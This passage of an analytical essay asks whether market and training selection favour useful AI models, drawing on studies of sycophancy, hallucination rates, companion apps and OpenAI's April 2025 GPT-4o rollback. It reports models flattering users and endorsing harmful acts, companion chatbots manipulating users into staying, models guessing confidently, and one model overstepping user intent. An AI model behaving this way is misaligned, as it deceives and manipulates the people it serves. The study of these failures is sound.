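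The number of generations matters as well. If selectors catch 5% of the carriers and the advantage is 10%, a trait that starts in 1% of models needs more than 100 generations to reach half of them. At four generations a year, that would take over 25 years, which supports Boudry and Friederich's doubts about a slow build-up of selfishness in commercial models. A trait that doubles growth would get there in about seven generations, or less than two years. Hendrycks imagines AIs that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and at that speed even a trait with a 10% advantage would reach half of them within minutes. Whoever controls reproduction therefore controls how much time selectors have to notice a trait. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable criteria that regulators could use to judge when a deployed system has become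 evolvable enough to need controls on its copying. For models that companies still choose, build and sell, the more pressing unknown is $s$, which depends on what buyers reward.

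## Do buyers choose the most useful model?

If buyers could always tell which model did their work best, commercial selection would favour usefulness and little else. How well they can tell depends on the work. The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, such as desks, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, such as restaurant meals, which they can judge only by trying them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards. A car repair is often a credence good, because a driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

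### Code, letters and medical advice

The same AI model can be all three kinds of good, depending on the task. Code comes closest to a search good. Before signing a contract, a company can give several models the same programming job and compare how their code does on its own tests. So the market should select strongly for models whose code passes tests. But code that passes every test can still contain a security hole or be too tangled for the next programmer to change. Cognition, a coding company, designed its FrontierCode 2.0 test to catch more of these problems by grading whether a project's maintainer would accept the change.

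Everyday writing is mostly an experience good. Someone who asks for a letter of complaint can read the draft, judge whether the tone is right, and decide whether to use the model again. Summaries are harder to judge because the reader usually hasn't read the original, and so will notice clumsy prose more easily than a missing fact.

Medical and personal advice are credence goods. Most rashes clear up on their own, so a patient whose rash disappears learns little about whether the advice was good. Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's recommendation never finds out what staying would have been like.

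*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study of AI in expert markets, notes that human experts regularly use their knowledge to defraud or overcharge less informed customers, and that some customers stay away as a result. A developer that charges a flat subscription for its chatbot has no reason to have it recommend an unnecessary operation, but may gain from answers that keep people subscribed.

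Competition alone may not fix this. In a laboratory experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) found that competition among sellers of credence goods lowered prices and increased trade, but didn't make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable for inadequate treatment. Letting sellers build reputations made little difference.

The covariance from the Price equation makes the point more exact. Suppose a model has visible quality $v$ and hidden quality $h$, and buyers respond only to what they see. Its growth factor is then $w = a + bv$ plus noise unrelated to $h$, and

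$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,h) = b\,\mathrm{Cov}(v,h)$$

Buyers' choices can change a quality they cannot see only if it is correlated with one they can see. If models that write better prose also get more facts right, choosing models for their prose improves accuracy without anyone checking it, but accuracy gets worse if the changes that polish the prose also introduce errors.

Users can prefer a less accurate model if its mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose one model gets 5% of its answers wrong and users notice every mistake, while another gets 10% wrong but users notice only one mistake in five. Users would see error rates of 5% and 2%, so they would prefer the second model even though it is wrong twice as often.

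### What people do with models

Much of the public data on competing models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. It measures use in tokens, the words and fragments of words that models read and write. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens. Programming was the largest use, closely followed by roleplay. Roleplay and storytelling made up over half of the use of open-weight models.

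The study comes from staff at OpenRouter, which earns a fee on what customers spend, and at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Both companies stand to gain if customers need many models. The study's proportions are rough because its categories come from automatic labels on about 0.25% of prompts.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), written largely by OpenAI staff, found that by mid-2025 more than 70% of messages on consumer plans were unrelated to work, and only about 4% concerned programming. Most conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Programming, the use that buyers can check most easily, is therefore a small part of consumer use, although it dominates among developers.

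*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenRouter usage with benchmark scores. Programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while much weaker models dominated roleplay and translation. At least 90% of tokens went to models that scored well below the best available. Two of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft and another has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

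The programming result is what we would expect if buyers choose the most useful model. Roleplay has no correct answer, so a weaker model that tells a good story may be what the user needs. The translation result is more ambiguous, because cheap models may translate well enough that extra capability adds nothing, or customers who can't read the other language may not notice that a translation is worse.

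### How fast buyers switch

Models lose the lead quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model on OpenRouter usually kept first place for only a few months. The ten leading models of December 2025 had held about 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, reports that a developer's lead in quality for a given price lasts only months.

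This turnover overstates how often customers change suppliers. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, it drew most of its use from older models in the same lineage and had little effect on other companies' models. Lineages do compete for the lead, though, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of use on OpenRouter at some point in 2025.

Most individual users of a model soon leave it. The investor Tunguz (2025) concludes from OpenRouter's charts that most models lose 60–70% of their users within the first month. But Aubakirova and colleagues found a few groups that stayed longer. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in the fifth month. People who started using the same models later were less likely to stay.

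Their explanation is that some early users had a task no previous model could do, built their software around the first one that could, and then had little reason to switch. This is plausible, but the data don't show whether customers stayed because they were satisfied or because switching was too much trouble. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a few months later, which is better evidence of a good fit because they had tried leaving.

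Established companies seem to switch models less than OpenRouter's customers do. Demirer and colleagues also studied firms that bought models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The share using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but at most of these firms a single model still accounted for over 90% of use. They were probably trying out alternatives rather than choosing the best model for each task.

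Switching should be easiest on OpenRouter, because customers can often change models by editing a line of code. Someone with two years of conversations stored in a chat app has more to lose by switching. OpenRouter's data therefore probably show an upper limit on how quickly buyers leave a worse model.

### Price, speed and distribution

The two studies report different effects of price because they make different comparisons. Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that those costing 10% less had only 0.5–0.7% more use. Better models usually cost more, so differences in quality hide much of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that run the same model, as its price varied from day to day, and estimated that a 10% price cut raised use by slightly more than 10%. Their estimate is the better guide to what a price cut does, but it applies to the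 choice of supplier, not the choice of model.

Even the larger figure is surprisingly low, since one might expect the cheapest of several companies selling access to identical weights to get nearly all the business. Speed is one reason it doesn't. In about one in seven offers, the supplier ran an open-weight model more than five times as fast as the slowest supplier of the same model. Inertia may be another reason.

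At the end of 2025, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet had less than 30% of OpenRouter's tokens. Their share soon rose much higher, although Aubakirova and colleagues had thought it had reached an equilibrium. Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July.

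Use of these closed models almost tripled in those six months, from 4.6 to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, while use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold. A study that Taboga cites put average prices in mid-2025 at $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still held, and all the other models were open, the closed models' 23% of tokens would bring in about 70% of the revenue. The cheaper lineages were therefore winning on use, but the expensive ones may still have been earning more money to pay for successors.

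Large savings do persuade some companies to switch models. Taboga describes a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Such a buyer is still choosing for usefulness if the cheaper model does the job, since buyers care about results per dollar. The price of a given level of capability also falls quickly within a company's own range. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the benchmark score of the company's earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

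Buyers pay for more than the model itself. Taboga lists the software that manages a model's work, connections to search and company databases, enough chips to serve everyone, and a supplier that customers can hold to a contract. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much the chips matter. In July 2026 it came close to the best American models on benchmarks, although it produced text less than half as fast as the leading ones. Within days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve the demand, so for a time computing capacity limited the model's spread more than its quality did.

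The OECD brief warns that companies that control operating systems, cloud services or office software can bundle their own models with them, make those models the default and make it harder for customers to leave. A default can give a mediocre model high fitness because many people never choose a model. Selection then acts on whatever made the company large, which may have nothing to do with AI.

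Adoption figures don't show whether buyers get what they pay for. A US Census Bureau survey analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports 69% adoption in a survey of executives. Part of the gap may come from who answered, since most firms are small and the Census survey found AI use concentrated in large ones.

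Barrero and colleagues also found that firms saw little effect from AI on their productivity over the previous three years. Most of these firms therefore chose and kept their AI tools without a measurable gain to guide them, though the benefits may take time to appear, as they did with earlier technologies.

### Does guessing cost a model its place?

Factual reliability gives a more direct test, because outsiders can measure it even when users can't. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, tests models on difficult questions about law, health, software and other subjects. The company has worked with Google DeepMind on another benchmark. AA-Omniscience's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A model that always admits ignorance scores 0%, and one that always guesses scores close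 to 100%.

Hallucination rates differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second overall and reports a hallucination rate of 59% for it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, just behind it, had a rate of 11%, and the older Gemini 4 Argon had 4%. Astra ranks near the top despite its readiness to guess.

Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, had the highest accuracy when the company compared models on the updated test, answering 68% of questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46. This implies that it answered about 22% of questions wrong, so it guessed on roughly two-thirds of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The same arithmetic gives Carbon about 59% right and 5% wrong.

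Which of the two models is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 gives nine more right answers per hundred questions and seventeen more wrong ones, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. That is surely true for medical questions, but not for a pub quiz. A user who can't recognize the mistakes sees only that Fable 5.1 gives a definite answer to about 90 questions out of a hundred and Carbon to about 64.

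The way a test is scored also affects how models behave. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of guessing correctly. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, guessing raises the expected score by $p$. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing changes the expected score by $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, which is positive only when the model is more likely right than wrong. A developer who trains for the first kind of test will tend to produce a model that guesses.

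The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index penalizes guessing only lightly. It gives factual accuracy 10% of the weight and avoiding hallucination 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If the hallucination rate counts in direct proportion, cutting Astra's from 59% to 4% would add less than three points to its score. Still, fewer hallucinations can help a model's reputation. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's large gain over earlier Gemini models to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent.

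It is harder to say whether they win customers. Google at first released both Argon and Carbon only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), so their early use can't be compared with that of models anyone could buy. A high rank also doesn't guarantee high adoption, since much use goes to models well below the top. The evidence shows that a model can guess often and still rank highly, but not that buyers are indifferent to the guessing.

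Some buyers seem to care how useful a model is. On OpenRouter, people spent more per token on questions about health and finance than on most other subjects, and Aubakirova and colleagues think this probably reflects a demand for accuracy. But the higher spending shows only that customers want accuracy, not that they get it. Customers who can't check a model's accuracy may treat a high price as proof of quality.

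Professional buyers can also create their own tests. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, worked with Artificial Analysis on a legal benchmark that gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A law firm that consults such results can judge some of a model's quality before buying, which makes that part of the model a search good rather than a credence good. Someone asking a model about chest pain is unlikely to check a benchmark first.

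### Does alignment sell?

The best historical evidence that buyers choose the most useful model is InstructGPT. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to continue text and often failed to do what its users wanted. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar requests. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). People wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts, and the researchers trained the model to produce answers that people would rank highly.

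Raters preferred the answers of a version of GPT-3 with alignment training and 1.3 billion weights to those of the original, which had 175 billion. In this case alignment training mattered more to users than a hundredfold increase in size. OpenAI made the new models the default for its paying customers in January 2022, and ChatGPT, released that November, used a similar method. The technique began as alignment research and made language models into a product that the public could use.

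Businesses also want alignment so they can predict what a model will do. A bank can't build a customer service system on a model that follows its instructions only most of the time. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies also want documented handling of their data and a supplier they can hold liable. Developers now advertise alignment alongside capability. For example, OpenAI's product page *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the most intelligent and best aligned in the world. OpenAI presumably thinks customers care about alignment, but its advertising isn't evidence that the claim is true.

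Some of this demand is for promises from the company, which it can make even if its model is badly aligned. Faults in the model don't always stop customers from buying it either. Moonshot acknowledged that Kimi K3 could be excessively proactive when a request was ambiguous, making unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. That is a failure of alignment by almost any definition, and it affects the customer directly. Demand still exceeded Moonshot's capacity. Early subscribers may not have known about the fault, or may have thought the model was worth having anyway.

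The more serious objection is that customers pay for obedience and visible quality, which are only parts of alignment. A model can follow its user's instructions perfectly while harming someone else. InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following instructions, including bad ones. It wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when users asked it to be respectful, but far more when they asked for toxic text.

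Buyers have a commercial reason to avoid a model that leaks their files or loses them customers, but much less reason to avoid one that writes convincing fake reviews for them, unless they risk legal trouble or damage to their reputation. A landlord who uses a model to write misleading advertisements gets the service he paid for, and the harm falls on his tenants.

Selection for alignment should therefore be strongest when the person who chooses the model also suffers from its failures and notices them. Someone whose coding agent deletes their database suffers from the failure and notices it, but someone whose model gives them bad advice in a confident and sympathetic tone suffers without noticing.

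OpenAI's researchers asked raters to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when collecting training data, then to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Customers aren't given that second instruction, and they can reward an answer that only seems helpful.

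## Do people prefer models that flatter them?

People who describe a quarrel to a chatbot tend to prefer one that takes their side, even though its support makes them less willing to apologize. The fullest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The study first tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, and found that on average they approved of what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. One set of 2,000 messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took their side in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some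 work.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested what such approval does to people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to the other model, and were 10% less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. Sycophantic replies raised their sense of being right by 43% and 62%, and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 21% and 28%. The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covered only two of the three experiments, with 1,604 participants, so older summaries give slightly different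 figures.

Participants still preferred the sycophantic model. They rated its answers 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it 6–9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. They often described it as objective or fair. The reply affected their judgement equally whether it sounded warm or machine-like. Participants who thought a person had written the reply trusted it more, but were swayed no more than those who thought an AI had written it.

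Advice about a quarrel is a credence good, meaning people can't easily judge its quality even after taking it, so the advice they like may well not be the advice that helps them. But the experiments compared a model that told people they were right with one that told them they were wrong, so participants may have been avoiding criticism rather than seeking praise.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots in random order, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one valued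 its objective advice. In a separate experiment, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot well above the neutral one for emotional support but about equal for information, so they seem to know that it doesn't give better advice.

People show a similar preference when discussing politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed topics such as gun control and abortion with chatbots. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them, and considered the agreeable ones unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, talking to the sycophantic chatbot made views 2.7 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4 points. A chatbot without special instructions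 had no significant effect on extremity.

Rathje and colleagues also found that validation made the conversation enjoyable, while a one-sided choice of facts made people's views more extreme. A developer could therefore keep the validation, give balanced facts, and probably lose little approval. But customers who already think the one-sided chatbot is unbiased give the developer no reason to make that change.

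### How much flattery is enough

Adding more flattery to an already agreeable model doesn't seem to make it more popular. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money, forecasting share prices and giving money to a stranger. Participants talked to an ordinary chatbot before some decisions and to one instructed to be more sycophantic before others. They rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. For some participants, this choice determined which chatbot they got next.

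These differences are tiny, but in the opposite direction to the earlier ones. The same participants chose GPT-5.2 over the older GPT-4o by 5.6 points, so on these tasks the model's quality affected their choices more than flattery did.

Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for what the participant was already inclined to do than against it. Even so, it moved people away from their first inclination on average and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. More than 80% of the 249 researchers they surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would push people further toward their first inclination. A model can be sycophantic and still leave its users better off if it also gives them enough information they hadn't considered.

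Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions, including one meant to flatter less than the default. This "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. The default had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four. The table shows how each version did on a separate test, in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, and how much higher participants rated it than the objective version on five-point scales.

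| Version | Right answers under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the other three versions about equally, and all of them more than the objective one. The policy questions had no right answers, so people weren't knowingly choosing falsehoods. The instructions may have changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree, so some of the gap could be a reaction to bluntness. In a second study, on writing emails, the four versions led to final drafts of about the same quality.

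Together, these results suggest that popularity rises with sycophancy up to a point and then levels off or declines. A simple way to write this is

$$w = w_{\max} - k\,(s - s^*)^2$$

where $w$ is a model's growth factor, $s$ its sycophancy, $s^*$ the most popular level, and $k$ how steeply growth falls on either side. If the models on sale all sit close to $s^*$, those slightly above it grow about as fast as those slightly below. The selection term in the Price equation is then near zero, and buyers look indifferent to flattery. But a developer who made its model much blunter than the rest would still lose customers. Biologists call this stabilizing selection. It would keep models at roughly their current level of sycophancy, which Conlon and Schwardmann think companies may already have matched to users' tastes.

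### When users notice

Users who recognize flattery often dislike it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what people write about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some found its feedback meaningless once they realized it would validate any position. Others lost motivation when they discovered that their confidence in a project was based on flattery. But some valued the validation and credited it with improving their mental health.

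Declarations of friendship can also backfire. In *CompanionSim* (2026), Americans rated chatbots that behaved like companions as slightly less likable and less trustworthy than chatbots that didn't. Claims to have a relationship with the user lowered ratings most consistently. Women accounted for much of the effect, and men's ratings didn't change significantly.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, reasoned that a model that adapts its opinions to the user's might seem insincere. Conlon and Schwardmann report that Sun and Wang's experiment found that agreement raised trust when it came without flattery. Compliments are easy to spot, but users who believe they are right will take agreement as a sign of the model's good judgement. If users penalize only what they notice, commercial selection should remove the praise and leave the agreement, which probably does more harm.

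Much of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from what they compared. People prefer sycophantic models to models that criticize them, and usually to neutral ones, but not to a default model that already agrees most of the time. The topic matters too. Cheng, Ibrahim and Rathje and their colleagues studied quarrels, personal problems and politics, where being right is part of how people see themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants mostly had less at stake personally, and asked for AI help more often when a task had a correct answer or was complex.

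### From ratings to training

Users' preferences affect models most directly through training. A developer asks people to compare a model's answers, as was done for InstructGPT. It then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores, even if nobody asks for flattery.

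*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reports sycophancy in five AI assistants and evidence that people's ratings can favour agreement even when it is no more truthful.

More recent work suggests that the preference is real but varies between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), who work at Meta, which trains models on data of this kind, examined three large collections of ratings. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where hired raters picked the more helpful answer; by 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public voted; and by 1.5 points in Community Alignment, where people in five countries compared four answers at a time. Much of the preference appeared where agreement was appropriate because the user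 was right. The researchers conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters teach models to flatter.

Those margins look small partly because the two answers in a pair were often equally agreeable. In the pairs that differed, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. A 59% preference can still have a large effect, because training can exaggerate it. In a common version of this training, a penalty $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point, and the share of agreeable answers moves from $p$ to $p'$ according to

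$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the extra reward for agreeing. A reward model that reproduces a 59% preference has $\Delta r = \ln(0.59/0.41) \approx 0.36$. If the model starts by agreeing half the time, a penalty of $\beta = 1$ raises that to 59%, and a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.2$ raises it to 86%. These values of $\beta$ are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the reward model doesn't distinguish deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly warn that data full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself is rewarded.

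Raters' preference for agreeable answers depends heavily on who they are and what they are asked to judge. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Developers can therefore reduce the pressure on models to flatter by changing the raters and their instructions.

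Replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote scoring rules for an automated judge that emphasized values likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness. Training a small model on these rules produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training it on rules that played down the same values. They also cite an experiment in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. That would be a correlated response, since the training aimed only at warmth.

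Personalization had a larger effect than the judge's rules. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points. Memory features that make an assistant more convenient could therefore make it more sycophantic without further training.

It is less clear whether models are becoming more sycophantic over time. Rozado's *The Age of AI Flattery* describes an informal test of 2,400 simulated conversations in which the user objected to the model's first answer. Some models flattered the user in around 10% of replies and others in more than half, and newer models such as GPT-4.1 flattered more than older ones. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 models from eight companies and found that the earliest were somewhat less sycophantic, but they found no clear trend since 2024. Their test is broader and more systematic, and we would expect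 a plateau if developers had already reached the most popular level of sycophancy.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena's votes also feed a public ranking. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the procedure. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the more helpful answer. The site turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. In the usual formula, the chance that model A beats model B is

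$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. A high rank brings attention and customers, which gives developers a reason to build models that win votes.

A vote records which answer won but not why, so if visitors like long answers, headings or a cheerful tone, those features raise a model's rating just as correct answers do. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that models can become overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site. The site's voters also favoured the more agreeable answer, by 7.8 points on low-stakes claims and 16.3 on high-stakes claims. Among the hired raters in HH-RLHF, the margin instead fell from 12.5 points to 2.9 as the stakes rose.

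An undisclosed policy also let a small group of companies test several versions privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several versions of their own on the real site and found that this gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

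Private testing speeds up selection for votes when the versions differ in style, because a developer that releases the top scorer is selecting for whatever voters enjoyed. If the versions are identical, the top one scored highest by luck, which distorts the ranking but doesn't change what models are like.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or characters to talk to. Many earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or extras, so longer conversations can directly bring in more revenue. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six of these apps do when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who chatted briefly and then announced that it was leaving.

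On average, 37.4% of replies from five of the apps tried to manipulate the user into staying. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. These replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, pleas not to go, hints at something interesting still to come, and descriptions of physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, did none of this. It focuses on wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that revenue from engagement encourages manipulation, but one app is weak evidence for it.

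The tactics briefly kept people from leaving. In an experiment, 1,161 adults each chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. When it said that it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The chatbot also kept people longer by begging, complaining or talking of grabbing their arm. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave.

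This is the clearest case of engagement without benefit, but these tactics don't necessarily raise an app's fitness. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people a short exchange from a fictional app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average answer was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 when the app begged the user to stay and 74 when it pretended to grab the user's arm. When the app hinted at one more thing, the average was 43, no worse than after the neutral farewell. This hint, the tactic that held people longest, was also one of the least likely to drive them away. An A/B test that measured both how long people stayed and whether they quit the app would favour it over the cruder tactics.

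The apps don't seem to have optimized their goodbyes in this way yet. Such hints made up only about 16% of the manipulative replies, while complaints about leaving too soon made up 34% and suggestions that the user was hurting the chatbot made up 21%. These cruder lines may come from fiction in the training data or from the characters' descriptions rather than from measurements. If so, better measurement could make the apps more manipulative and their manipulation harder to notice.

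### Who comes back after a year

None of these experiments measures whether people keep using a model. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would return, and De Freitas and colleagues asked whether people would abandon an app they had never used. Conlon and Schwardmann observed a real choice, but only for the next task in the same session. Lower satisfaction also doesn't always mean less use, even within a single conversation. Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with the objective model but exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others.

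Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those given a chatbot talked to it every other day. Users of the sycophantic model felt increasingly understood by it, and by the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of a neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. But the researchers chose which chatbot people used and how often. In a market, users who tired of the flattery could have left, and others might have grown attached and used it every day.

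Small differences in retention add up. If one model keeps 90% of its users each month and another keeps 91.5%, the first has 28% of them left after a year and the second has 34%. That monthly gap is as small as the preference Conlon and Schwardmann found for the less sycophantic chatbot, and a short trial could easily miss it or get its direction wrong. A single session can also be misleading. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps have sessions as long as those of gaming platforms but lose a lot of users in the long run. Flattery could follow the same pattern if users enjoy it at first and later stop believing it, or it could keep them for years if they never notice it. Developers have the records to find out which happens, but they often have to choose a release after only weeks of testing, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

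## What happened when user approval decided a release?

In April 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the model so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. Outsiders rarely learn why a developer picked one version of a model over another, but they know a good deal about this case because OpenAI published a post-mortem and dozens of its current and former employees talked to reporters.

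### How the update passed every test

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains each update with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it newer data. Each change looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

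A small calculation shows how harmless changes can add up like this. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's primary score by $p$ and raises its user-feedback score by $u$, and that training gives user feedback a share $a$ of the total weight. Flattery then pays if

$$a > \frac{p}{p+u}$$

As an invented example, if $p = 0.3$ and $u = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. Suppose $a$ starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1. Either change alone raises $a$ to only 0.3, so flattery still isn't worthwhile, but both together raise it to 0.4, and it becomes worthwhile. An interaction of this kind would explain why testing the changes one at a time revealed nothing.

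OpenAI then reviewed the finished model. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly dealt with malicious users. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because of a few subjective remarks, and it chose to launch. In its post-mortem, OpenAI called this the wrong decision.

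The rollout began on Thursday, April 24. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Candidate "HH"

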